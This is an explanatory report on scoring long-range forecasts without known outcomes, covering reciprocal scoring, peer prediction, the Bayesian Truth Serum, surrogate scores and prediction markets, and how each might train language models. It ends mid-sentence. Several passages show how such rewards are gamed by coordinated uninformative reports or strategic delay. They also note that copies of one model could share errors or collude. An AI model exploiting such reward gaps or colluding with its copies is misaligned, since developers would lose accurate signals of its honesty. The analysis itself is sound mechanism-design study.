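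Court and colleagues (2018) rewarded people for predicting the median forecast of Australian films' box-office revenue. Participants did better than random guessing, but were much more accurate when the reward depended on actual revenue. The two rewards applied to different questions, so the questions rewarded on actual revenue may have been easier.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

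The largest use of reciprocal scoring on distant questions was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In a post written with the institute, Hadshar reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions within their own group, then joined mixed teams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) notes that the organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be awarded after those dates.

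For later years, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would forecast. The reciprocal score depended on their predictions about these two groups, so participants could state unusual views of their own without lowering their scores. However, the score did not directly reward them for stating their own views honestly.

The people with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic risk. The table shows median forecasts for AI risk by 2100.

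| By 2100, AI causes... | All superforecasters | Superforecasters in top fifth | All AI experts | AI experts in top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| death of over 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| human population below 5,000 | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Relying only on the experts with the best reciprocal scores would cut the experts' estimate of extinction risk to less than a tenth of its original value, although the top fifth contained only five experts. This would be justified if people who predict other people's forecasts well also tend to predict the future well.

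Hadshar points out another possible explanation. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' views, and superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may already have known one another's views.

People may also assume that others agree with them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants who were especially worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. This mistake lowers their reciprocal scores whether or not their own forecasts are right. But it doesn't explain why the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave estimates of extinction risk even lower than the superforecasters'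 median.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than simply extending current trends.

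Accuracy on these 38 questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. If the participants who best predicted others' forecasts had given low estimates of risk because they were better forecasters in general, the participants who were most accurate on these questions should have tended to give low estimates too. The test is limited because many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

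There is less evidence on whether people who predict their peers well are also more accurate. Hadshar refers to evidence that the two are correlated for short-range forecasts, but says it is unclear whether this extends to long-range ones. The institute's summary of the 38 questions compares accuracy with views on risk but not with reciprocal scores.

The resolved questions show that proven forecasters can share a mistake. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts.

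Suppose a developer had trained a model on the Olympiad question with the superforecasters' 2.3% as the target. A forecast of 30% would have received a penalty of 0.077, while copying the panel would have received none. The penalties against the actual outcome would have been 0.49 for the 30% forecast and 0.95 for the panel's. Training on the panel's forecast would have favoured the worse forecast, and the developer would have had no sign of the error until the question resolved.

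The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The institute plans to use them to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views about long-term risk.

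## What does peer prediction add to rewarding agreement?

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another have a reason to report what they expect others to say. In peer prediction, people report only what they observed. A program uses each report to predict someone else's, then scores that prediction with a proper scoring rule. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) introduced the method in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, mainly for product reviews and grant panels, but they also mention outcomes that become known too late to motivate people.

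### From a report to a prediction

Dana and Eli, from the coin example, each flip the same coin once in private. Whichever side the coin favours comes up 80% of the time, so their flips match 68% of the time. Eli is Dana's reference forecaster. The program predicts a 68% chance that he will report heads if Dana reports heads, and a 32% chance if she reports tails. Dana's reward is the log score of that prediction.

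Suppose Dana saw heads and Eli reports honestly. Her expected rewards are

reporting heads: 0.68 log 0.68 + 0.32 log 0.32 = −0.627

reporting tails: 0.68 log 0.32 + 0.32 log 0.68 = −0.898.

Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. Dana needn't do any of this arithmetic, provided she trusts the program and expects Eli to be honest.

Rewarding agreement would also work with this coin, because Eli most likely saw whatever Dana saw. Rewarding agreement fails when one answer is much more common than the other. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one pleases 85% of buyers and a bad one 45%. A buyer who dislikes the product still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer will like it, so a reward for agreement would lead her to claim that she liked it too. Under peer prediction, that claim would be scored as a prediction that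 the next buyer has a 71% chance of liking it, which she thinks is too high. Her expected score is −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for a false one.

The method also rewards effort. If Dana reports without flipping the coin, her expected score is −0.763, which is 0.136 lower than if she flips it and reports honestly. The designer can multiply all the scores by a constant large enough that this difference outweighs the effort of doing the research.

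### When everyone gives the same report

Now suppose Eli always reports heads, whatever he sees. Dana then scores log 0.68, or −0.386, by always reporting heads, and −1.139 by reporting tails. The same is true for Eli if Dana always reports heads, so this is an equilibrium too. Their reports now match every time, and both score higher than they would by being honest (−0.627). Honest reports match only 68% of the time because the two flips sometimes differ.

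Miller and colleagues suggest taking each person's reward out of another person's, so that the rewards add up to zero and the group as a whole can't gain. But then the average reward is zero for both honest and constant reporting, and constant reporting takes no effort. They also suggest choosing each person's reference forecaster after the reports are in, looking for suspicious patterns, and sending doubtful cases to an outside expert.

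### Subtracting the agreement that takes no evidence

A better fix uses several questions. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues, 2016) builds on a mechanism that Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed in 2013 for questions with two possible answers. Suppose Dana and Eli both flip coin A, only Dana flips coin B, and only Eli flips coin C. Dana earns 1 point if their reports on A match, and loses 1 point if her report on B matches his report on C.

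If both are honest, they match 68% of the time on A and 50% of the time across B and C, so Dana earns 0.68 − 0.50, or 0.18. If both always report heads, she earns 1 − 1, or 0. Reporting at random also earns 0. If both report the opposite of what they saw, she earns 0.18, the same as when both are honest.

Dana and Eli must not know which coin they share. If they knew it was A, they could both report heads on A, while Dana reported heads on B and Eli reported tails on C. Each would earn a full point without looking at any coin.

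Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to questions with more than two answers and called the result correlated agreement. The designer works out which pairs of answers occur together more often than chance. In the coin example, both people see heads 34% of the time, compared with 25% if their flips were unrelated. Two people gain a point if their answers to the same question form such a pair, and lose a point if their answers to different questions do. No strategy scores higher than honesty, and reporting without evidence always scores lower. With enough questions, the designer can estimate the correlations from the reports, though the guarantee is then slightly weaker.

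Correlated agreement has a weakness for forecasting, because it can treat different answers as interchangeable. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with other people's answers. Forecasts of 60% and 70% could easily have the same pattern, because both tend to accompany high forecasts from other people. A forecaster who believed 70% would then expect to score just as well by reporting 60%.

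Another fix is to reward a report for how much it improves the prediction of someone else's report over the base rate. Without Dana's report, the best prediction of Eli's report is 50%, which gets a log score of −0.693. With her honest report, the expected score rises to −0.627, so her expected reward is the difference, 0.066. This difference is the *mutual information* between their reports. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes a family of mechanisms by Kong and Schoenebeck that rewards mutual information and allows any pattern of correlation between people's signals.

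The designer must calculate the base rate from the actual reports. If everyone always reports heads, the base rate becomes 100%, Dana's report adds nothing, and she earns 0. If the designer kept the base rate at 50%, the same strategy would earn 0.307, far more than honest reporting would.

These repairs need many questions. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) notes that recent mechanisms for a single question typically pay people for some improvement over their peers. Lehmann describes one by Schoenebeck and Yu that uses three people. The first predicts the second's report, sees the third's report, and predicts the second's again. In the coin example, an honest report from the third person improves the expected log score of the first person's prediction by 0.034. If everyone always reports heads, the first person's initial prediction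 is already perfect, so the third person's report can't improve it.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

In Miller and colleagues' mechanism, the designer must know the prior and how often each signal occurs in each state. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, gets the missing information from the participants by asking two questions:

1. What is your answer?
2. What share of people will give each answer?

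Let x_k be the share of people who give answer k, and let y_k be the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. A person who gives answer k and predicts shares p₁, p₂ and so on scores

log(x_k / y_k) + α Σ_j x_j log(p_j / x_j).

The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions of the shares, with a maximum of zero for an exact prediction. The designer chooses the weight α.

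Rewarding surprisingly common answers encourages honesty because people treat their own evidence as a sample of everyone's. Someone who saw heads predicts that 68% of people will report heads, while someone who saw tails predicts that 32% will. Each therefore expects their own answer to be more common than the crowd predicts.

Suppose each member of a large, honest crowd flips a coin that favours heads. If 80% report heads and the geometric mean of their predictions for heads is 58%, those who reported heads score log(0.80/0.58), or about 0.31, and those who reported tails score −0.62. When the coin favours tails, the two scores swap. A person who saw heads thinks there is an 80% chance that the coin favours heads, so their expected score from the first part is 0.13 for reporting heads and −0.43 for reporting tails. An answer can score highly even if only a minority gives it, as long as people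 predicted an even smaller minority.

The serum also has uninformative equilibria. If everyone reports heads and predicts that everyone else will too, both parts of the score are zero. With α = 1, an honest crowd's total score also averages zero. With a smaller α, honest reports score higher on average than constant ones, but a crowd that systematically swaps heads and tails still scores as well as an honest one.

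The original version needs a large crowd, though Lehmann cites later ones that work with as few as two people. He also says that researchers could use the two answers to check whether participants share a prior, but that no study has reported doing so.

### Recovering a proper score from noisy reports

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) treats a peer's report as a noisy copy of the truth and corrects for the noise. Suppose Dana has seen heads and so believes there is an 80% chance that the coin favours heads. If the program used the Brier score to compare her forecast directly with Eli's report, her best forecast would be 68%, the chance that he reports heads.

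Let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the ordinary penalties for a forecast of q when the coin favours heads and when it favours tails. Let e₁ be the chance that Eli wrongly reports tails, and e₀ the chance that he wrongly reports heads. The surrogate penalty is

[(1 − e₀)S(q, 1) − e₁S(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if Eli reports heads, and

[(1 − e₁)S(q, 0) − e₀S(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁) if he reports tails.

Both error rates are 0.2 here. For a forecast of 80%, the ordinary Brier penalties are 0.04 for heads and 0.64 for tails, and the surrogate penalties are −0.16 if Eli reports heads and 0.84 if he reports tails. When the coin favours heads, Eli reports heads 80% of the time, so the average surrogate penalty is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84, or 0.04. When it favours tails, the average is 0.64. These averages equal the ordinary Brier penalties, so Dana does best by reporting 80%.

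The correction makes individual scores noisier. If Eli's error rates were 0.4, the two penalties would be −1.16 and 1.84. At 0.5, his reports would contain no information and the formula would divide by zero.

When the designer doesn't know the error rates, Liu and Chen estimate them by giving each question to three people and comparing the reports over many questions. The designer can't tell from this comparison whether the crowd is honest or reverses every answer, so they must also know which answer is correct more often. With these coins, both answers are correct equally often, so the designer would have to add some coins whose bias is already known. Honesty is then the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as everyone uses the same strategy on all their questions and the reports contain some information.

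Liu and Chen found that, on seven sets of human judgments, these scores ranked people's answers much as true proper scores did. The scores also came close to participants' real average Brier scores in a large forecasting competition. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used surrogate scores, correlated agreement and three other peer-based scores to choose the best forecasters in 14 datasets without looking at the outcomes. For each question, they combined the forecasts of the top tenth, or of the top ten people if that was more. These combined forecasts were more accurate than those from four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts, and accuracy didn't differ significantly among the five scores. As in Witkowski and colleagues' test of proxy scores, though, the forecasters weren't trying to earn these scores.

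### Signals and probabilities

Most of these mechanisms elicit a signal, meaning one of a few possible observations, and not the probability of an event.

| Mechanism | What people report | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Peer prediction (2005) | A signal | The prior, and how often each signal occurs in each state |
| Correlated agreement | A signal | Many similar questions |
| Payment for mutual information | A signal | Many similar questions |
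| Bayesian Truth Serum | A signal, and the expected shares of others' answers | A large crowd |
| Surrogate scoring rules | A signal or the probability of the event | Peers' error rates, or enough similar questions to estimate them |

In the coin example, the designer can convert a signal into a probability, since seeing heads implies an 80% chance that the coin favours heads. But evidence about a treaty or a new technology doesn't fall into two known categories. Miller and colleagues offer a partial solution for questions with two possible states. Under some conditions on the signals, the designer can divide the probability scale into equal ranges, such as tenths, and use the quadratic score. If the others report honestly, each person does best by choosing the range that contains their belief. The Bayesian Truth Serum elicits probabilities in its second question, but they are about other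 people's answers, not the event.

### What the mechanisms assume

Most of the mechanisms assume a common prior. Suppose Dana has private reasons to think there is a 90% chance that the coin favours heads. Even after seeing tails, she thinks there is a 62% chance that Eli saw heads, so under Miller and colleagues' mechanism she expects a higher score from reporting heads. Miller and colleagues suggest letting people report such beliefs separately, before they see the evidence. Shared priors seem unlikely for many long-range questions. For example, the superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament still disagreed widely about AI after months of discussion.

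The multi-question mechanisms also need similar questions. According to *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), correlated agreement requires that the participants be alike, that the tasks look identical in advance, and that nobody know which tasks the designer will use for the bonus and which for the penalty. Questions about 2040 don't look identical in advance. If half of them have an obvious conventional answer of Yes and half an obvious No, two people who always give the conventional answer will match every time on shared questions and half the time on different ones, so each earns 0.5 without doing any research.

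Many proofs also assume that people's evidence is independent once the truth is known. Dana's and Eli's flips both depend on the coin's bias, but neither flip affects the other. Forecasters who read the same newspapers and use the same models violate this assumption, and when they agree because of shared mistakes, it looks as if they agree because of knowledge.

Suppose Dana and Eli stop flipping the coins and report heads for every coin with an even serial number and tails for the rest. Half the coins have even numbers, so the multi-question mechanism pays them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, compared with 0.18 for honesty. Payment for mutual information gives them 0.693, compared with 0.066 for honesty. If three people do this under Liu and Chen's scheme, they always agree, so the designer would estimate that they never make mistakes.

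Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved that this problem is general. They considered every mechanism that calculates rewards from reports alone, needs no advance knowledge of the signals, and works with any group of three or more. For each one, there are situations in which honest reporting is not the equilibrium with the highest reward for everyone. If the useful signal takes effort to obtain and a useless one takes none, there are situations in which everyone does better by reporting the useless one. The proof relies on the designer being unable to tell which signal people are reporting. For instance, students grading one another's essays could coordinate on length or formatting without reading them.

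Forecasters can share an error even when they all report honestly. If they would make the same reports whether their common theory was right or wrong, any reward calculated only from those reports would be the same in both cases. The superforecasters who underestimated AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad could all have been honest, and none of the repairs would have revealed their mistake.

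### Players who learned to lie

In theory, people might still choose the honest equilibrium because it is the obvious one. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 1,988 people recruited online. In the game, players act as a group of children visiting a house that is equally likely to be one of two types. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both give out gummy bears the rest of the time. Each player privately receives one sweet and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each player according to how their claim compares with the other players' claims.

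The players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of previous claims and played for 20 or 30 rounds. Gao, Mao and colleagues used a statistical model to infer the players' strategies from their claims. The table shows how the games ended under four payment rules.

| Rule | Expected pay for honesty | Pay if everyone makes the same claim | Games ending in coordinated false claims | Games ending in honesty |
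|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears | About 46% (all M&M's) | 5% or less |
| 2 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| 3 | $0.90 | $0.80, and one player can gain by switching | Under 5% (three against one) | None |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

The second rule rewards plain agreement. Players settled on reporting gummy bears, apparently because these were slightly more common, and some later gave that as their reason. The fourth rule only makes constant reports pay less than honesty. It stopped nearly all groups from settling on a single claim, but none of them settled on honesty.

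In a fifth version, each person played alone and received a flat $0.90 per round. Two-thirds told the truth throughout, though they had no financial reason to.

Lehmann cautions that this game made cheating unusually easy, since players saw exactly what each combination of claims would pay and had many rounds to coordinate. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured flat pay. The experiment didn't test the multi-question mechanisms either. But repeated rounds are hard to avoid when training a language model, which receives rewards over thousands of them.

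### Experiments that tested a promise

The Bayesian Truth Serum has a better experimental record, but Lehmann argues that most of it doesn't test the formula's incentives. The formula is hard to explain, so researchers usually told participants only that they would earn the most by being honest, which he calls the "intimidation method". This works if people believe the claim, whether or not the researchers calculate any scores. The claim may also be false, since honesty is only guaranteed to pay best if everyone else is honest and the other assumptions hold.

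Promising people that honesty will pay is enough to reduce exaggeration. In one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who had to donate what they pledged gave 44% of their earnings, while people making hypothetical pledges said they would give 77%. The hypothetical figure fell to 47% among those told that honesty would pay. Barrage and Lee found a smaller effect in votes on donating to a public good. About 40% voted to donate when the money was real and 81% when it was hypothetical, and the promise reduced the hypothetical figure to 66%.

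Frank and colleagues separated the effect of the promise from the effect of the scores. They asked people to report coin flips and dice rolls, and paid extra for reports of heads and high numbers. The promise reduced false reports, but showing people their scores as they went along added little. In contrast, participants in one of Weaver and Prelec's experiments saw their scores but received no promise. They were asked which names they recognized from a list that included invented ones, and they claimed to recognize fewer of the invented names as the survey went on. This is some evidence that people can learn to be honest from the formula's scores alone.

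The evidence that peer-based rewards can motivate research comes from peer betting, in which an answer is also a bet on how common that answer will be. Lehmann describes an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee in which participants were given a full explanation of the rewards and no hint that honesty was best. They had to identify which of two boxes was correct, and could draw marbles from that box as evidence if they first did an extra, unpaid task. They did the most extra tasks when their reward depended on the right answer, fewer under peer betting, and fewest for flat pay. Those who did more extra tasks were also more accurate. But a very similar mechanism had no effect on honesty in another study.

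There is little evidence on peer prediction for forecasting itself. Mandal and colleagues combined correlated agreement with proper scoring in an experiment meant to inform long-term forecasting, but participants in every group did worse than random guessing. Garcin and Faltings (2014) report in *Swissnoise* that peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets on their online polling platform.

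### Checking some of the answers

A designer who can get the true answer to some questions has a simpler option, which is to check a random share of reports against the truth and pay a flat amount for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that, for all the mechanisms they examined, replacing the flat payment with peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed and can increase it.

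For example, suppose Dana will flip a coin only if doing so raises her expected score by at least 0.03 points. When the designer checks a coin, Dana earns points for matching its true bias, minus her rate of matching across different coins. Honest reports earn an average of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 points per check, and reports based on serial numbers earn 0. If unchecked coins earn a fixed score, checking 10% of coins is enough to make flipping worthwhile (0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03), whatever Eli does.

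If the designer uses the multi-question mechanism for the unchecked coins, the serial-number trick scores 0.5 on each of them and honest reporting scores 0.18. The designer must now check about 56% of the coins before honest reporting scores higher overall. Peer prediction makes more checks necessary because they have to outweigh its reward for coordinating.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown also report that a peer-grading system with random checks and a flat reward worked well over three years in a large class. They describe an alternative by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers, with teachers checking the top layer and peer prediction rewarding the layers below. If students in the top layer grade honestly, those in the next layer do best by grading honestly too, and so on down. The final outcome plays a similar role in a chain of forecasts, where it keeps reporting honest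 at each step.

Checks are harder to arrange for long-range forecasts than for essays, since teachers can grade any essay but developers can't look up the answers to a random tenth of their questions about 2040. They could check questions that resolve within months, but a forecaster can identify those from their deadlines. If the reward for the other questions were fixed, the forecaster would then have no reason to research them. Peer prediction would give it a reason, but only if its peers were doing research too.

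## Can a prediction market work when the outcome is years away or never seen?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. An ordinary market pays based on the outcome, so traders have no reason to copy one another's mistakes, but they must wait for their money. A wait of years distorts the price, and if the question never resolves, the market can't pay anyone. A newer design instead pays traders according to the market's own final forecast.

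### Paying for improvement

The economist Robin Hanson proposed the standard payment rule in 2003. As Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, describes it, each trader replaces the market's current forecast with a new one and later receives

S(new forecast, outcome) − S(old forecast, outcome),

where S is a proper score. This is a *market scoring rule*. A trader can't change the old forecast's score, so someone who trades only once does best by reporting honestly.

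Suppose Dana and Eli bet on which side the coin from the earlier examples favours. The market starts at 50% for heads. Dana flips heads and raises the forecast to 80%. Under the log score, she earns log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47, if the coin does favour heads and loses 0.92 if it doesn't, so her expected gain is 0.193. Eli infers her flip from her forecast and combines it with his own. He moves the market to 94% if he saw heads and back to 50% if he saw tails.

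When the traders' payments are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the organiser owes only the final forecast's score minus the starting forecast's. In this example, that is at most 0.69, however many people trade. The organiser can also run the same rule as a more familiar market, in which a program buys and sells contracts and adjusts the price after each trade.

### When it pays to wait

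Honesty is harder to guarantee when Dana can trade both before and after Eli. Ban proves that Dana's and Eli's payments add up to the same total whatever Dana reports first, because her last forecast will include both traders' evidence. She therefore earns the most by making Eli's payment as small as possible.

In the coin example, she should report at once. The first flip reported is worth 0.193, and the second only 0.126 because it partly repeats the first. Ban cites an earlier proof that traders report promptly and honestly under the log score whenever their evidence is independent given the outcome.

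Other evidence is worth more in combination. In Ban's example, traders forecast a number x, and each clue is equally likely to be x + ε or x − ε, where ε is unknown. Traders can work out x only by averaging two different clues. An expert gets a clue on Sunday, the public gets one on Monday, and the expert gets another on Tuesday. If the expert reports honestly on Sunday, there is a 50% chance that Monday's clue reveals x to the market. If the expert stays silent until Tuesday, they have a 75% chance of being the one to announce x, which pays far more.

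Ban also worked out when this happens if traders' errors are normally distributed. Suppose Dana's typical error is half of Eli's and they start with no other information. Under the log score, she reports promptly and honestly only if the correlation between their errors is between −0.37 and 0.5. Under the Brier score, prompt honesty is not her best strategy at any correlation, because the score limits her loss from a wildly false first forecast and she can more than recover that loss by correcting the forecast later.

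Ban's remedy is to give later forecasts less weight, so that the payment becomes

k(t)S(new forecast, outcome) − k(t′)S(old forecast, outcome),

where t and t′ are the times of the two forecasts and k shrinks over time. A steep enough discount makes waiting unprofitable unless the errors are perfectly correlated. But the discount needed can be large. In the example above, Dana's first forecast must carry about 4.5 times the weight of her second if the correlation is 0.9, and about 49 times if it is 0.99. Copies of one language model could easily have correlations that high. If two copies exaggerate the same news by different amounts, anyone who sees both forecasts can work out the error and remove it, so each copy has a reason to wait for the other.

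Developers can avoid the problem by letting each copy forecast a question only once. They could also give every copy the final forecast's score. Ban shows that a copy then does best by being honest if the other copies are honest, but this shared score gives copies no reason to forecast promptly and rewards those that contribute nothing.

### What waiting does to the price

Real markets usually hold traders' money until the question resolves. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within ten years, and a savings account pays 4% interest. A No contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, pays 95 cents on average. But $1 in savings would grow to $1.48 by then, so the contract is worth only 0.95/1.48, or 64 cents, today.

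The prices of Yes and No add up to $1. If enthusiasts push Yes up to 30 cents, No costs 70 cents, and a trader who knows the true probability would still do better with the savings account. Buying No beats the savings account only when Yes costs more than 36 cents, so nobody gains by pushing the price of Yes down to 5 cents.

Let p be the true probability and D the amount $1 in savings would grow to. Informed traders stay out whenever the Yes price is between p/D and 1 − (1 − p)/D. The table shows this range for a 5% event.

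| Time to resolution | Buying Yes pays below | Buying No pays when Yes is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents |
| 1 year | 4.8 cents | 8.7 cents |
| 2 years | 4.6 cents | 12.2 cents |
| 10 years | 3.4 cents | 35.8 cents |

Most of the range lies above 5 cents because a bet against an unlikely event ties up much more money than a bet on it. For a likely event, the price tends to be too low instead.

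Page and Clemen (2013) found that prices in real markets were reasonably well calibrated near resolution but significantly biased for distant events. Their data covered more than 500,000 trades in 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, according to *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026). With more than 100 days left before resolution, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points.

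Tying up money in a bet can cost a trader more than the ordinary interest it would have earned. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, a forum post about Polymarket, describes a June when the market gave the Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky, though about 1% was realistic. Betting against them offered a fairly safe return of 16% a year. Traders passed it up, apparently because they wanted to keep their cash free for other bets before the election.

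### Paying interest on stakes

One remedy is to pay traders interest while they wait. If the market in the ten-year example paid 4% a year on the value of each contract, a No contract bought for 95 cents would earn as much on average as 95 cents in savings. Traders would then have a reason to push the price of Yes down to 5 cents.

Maresca reports that Kalshi, a US exchange, began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. Their rates were 3.25% and 4% when Maresca wrote. Both pay on a position's current value, so someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250, not $500. Traders who expect higher returns from stocks still have a reason to avoid these markets.

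Few long-running markets have resolved since these policies began, so Maresca simulated 400 markets with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, playing the traders. Each market had ten traders and an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%. Every trader privately saw 200 random draws made with that probability. They traded for ten rounds and could put their remaining money into a safe asset or a risky one. The event resolved after four days or two years.

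| Time to resolution | Interest on positions | Average price error | Share of wealth in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | No | 2.0 points | 75% |
| 2 years | No | 2.8 points | 17% |
| 4 days | Yes | 2.0 points | 74% |
| 2 years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points of error, and interest removed about 83% of that. The effect on participation was much larger.

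Maresca had extended an existing theory of these markets, which predicted a bias of about 6 points. Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the problem. But the simulated traders all had good evidence, so few of them would have pushed the price far from the truth. A long wait does the most harm when someone pushes the price away from the truth and informed traders have no reason to push it back. Maresca also suggests that real prices look worse because distant events are more uncertain, though uncertainty alone should make prices less informative, not miscalibrated.

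### Market prices as training labels

A developer could use today's market price as the target for a model's forecast of a distant event, as Levy did for shorter questions. The model would then learn to predict prices, including their bias. Averaging over thousands of questions removes random errors but not a tendency to overprice unlikely events. That tendency would affect many of the targets, since 83% of the 3,427 resolved yes-or-no Polymarket questions that Ye and colleagues collected for *HINDCAST* resolved No.

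Correcting the prices for interest doesn't solve the problem, because one price is compatible with many probabilities. At 4% interest, informed traders would not move a price of 20 cents on a two-year question if they thought the probability was anywhere from 13% to 22%. On a ten-year question, the range is 0 to 30%.

Prices close to resolution make better labels because traders then lose little by waiting for the payout. A developer could use the price a month before resolution as the target for a forecast made a year earlier. That price is less noisy than the outcome, but using it saves only a month of waiting. For a question about 2040, the only prices available now are from long before resolution. Markets that pay interest should provide better labels, but nobody can yet check their calibration over ten years.

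### A market that ends without an outcome

The self-resolving market that Srinivasan and colleagues proposed can finish in days, so nobody's money is tied up for years. It works as follows:

1. The organiser posts a starting probability.
2. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier reports, adds their own evidence and reports a probability once.
3. After every report, the market ends with a fixed probability α.
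4. The last report becomes the reference forecast, r. The organiser uses it to pay everyone except the last k forecasters.
5. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee.

If a forecaster changes the market's probability from q₀ to q, the payment is

r log(q/q₀) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

This is the market scoring rule with the log score, except that r replaces the outcome. It pays traders for reducing *cross-entropy*, which measures how poorly one set of probabilities predicts another. When Dana moves the market from 50% to 80%, she earns 0.39 if the final forecast is 94% and loses 0.83 if it is 6%.

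The flat fee is needed because a forecaster scored against their own report could jump from 50% to 99% and earn 0.64 without any evidence. The random ending keeps the last forecasters careful, because they don't know when they report whether the market is about to end. To score about T people on average, the organiser sets α to 1/(T + k). With T = 20 and k = 6, each forecaster has a 79% chance of being scored. That chance doesn't depend on the answer to the question, so it doesn't distort the incentive.

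### Why the last forecaster can replace the truth

Suppose Dana sees heads and her score depends on an honest forecast from Eli that ignores hers. He would report 80% if his flip matched hers and 20% otherwise, so her best report would be about 61%. In the self-resolving market, Eli sees her report first. If both are honest, he reports 94% when his flip matches hers, which happens 68% of the time, and 50% otherwise. His average forecast is 0.68 × 94% + 0.32 × 50%, or 80%, which is what Dana believes. This follows from the law of iterated expectations, which also justified scoring a forecast against a later one.

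But a forecaster who influences the reference forecast might gain by distorting it. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a market at 50% in which the first forecaster's evidence justifies either 49% or 99%. The second and last forecaster has evidence that changes the odds by only 1%. If the first forecaster's evidence justifies 49%, reporting that earns almost nothing, while falsely reporting 99% earns about 0.64 because the last forecaster believes the report and also ends near 99%.

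The lie becomes less profitable as later forecasters add independent evidence. Suppose the coin market is at 80% for heads and Dana sees heads again. If she honestly reports 94%, she earns 0.081 on average. She could instead pretend to have seen tails and report 50%, which would move the market more.

| Further flips the last forecaster knows about | Expected payment for honesty | Expected payment for the lie |
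|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | 0.223 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.081 | −0.101 |

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the influence of a false report shrinks exponentially with the number of later forecasters. They give a formula for k, the number of later forecasters needed to make honest reporting strictly the best strategy, and k is six for these coins.

Six is enough at ordinary prices but not for very unlikely events. If the market gives an event a 0.01% chance, a forecaster with evidence against it can still gain by pretending to have evidence for it, because six flips rarely correct such a small probability. Many more forecasters are also needed when one person knows much more than the rest. In the example with the false 99%, undoing the lie would take tens of thousands of later forecasters with equally weak evidence.

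### What constant reports earn

If everyone reports 90% regardless of their evidence, each scored forecaster after the first repeats the previous report and earns log(0.9/0.9), or zero. This is still an equilibrium, but forecasters expect to earn more when everyone is honest. The first forecaster is an exception, earning 0.37 for moving the market from 50% to 90%.

Srinivasan and colleagues also found a more profitable form of collusion in a version that scores each forecaster against the one k places later. If k is even, forecasters can alternate between 0% and 100%. Each forecast then contradicts the previous one, matches the one it is scored against and earns an infinite payment. Scoring everyone against the same final forecast prevents this. Forecasters could also all swap Yes and No without changing their payments, though Srinivasan and colleagues consider such coordination very unlikely.

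Another problem is that finding evidence takes effort. In the coin market, the first three flips are worth an average of 0.193, 0.126 and 0.092 to the people who report them. Once the next piece of evidence is worth less than the effort of finding it, forecasters do better by repeating the current forecast. Srinivasan and colleagues leave accounting for this effort to future work.

### Filling the market with copies of one model

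A developer could run this market with copies of a language model, but the proof of honesty relies on several assumptions:

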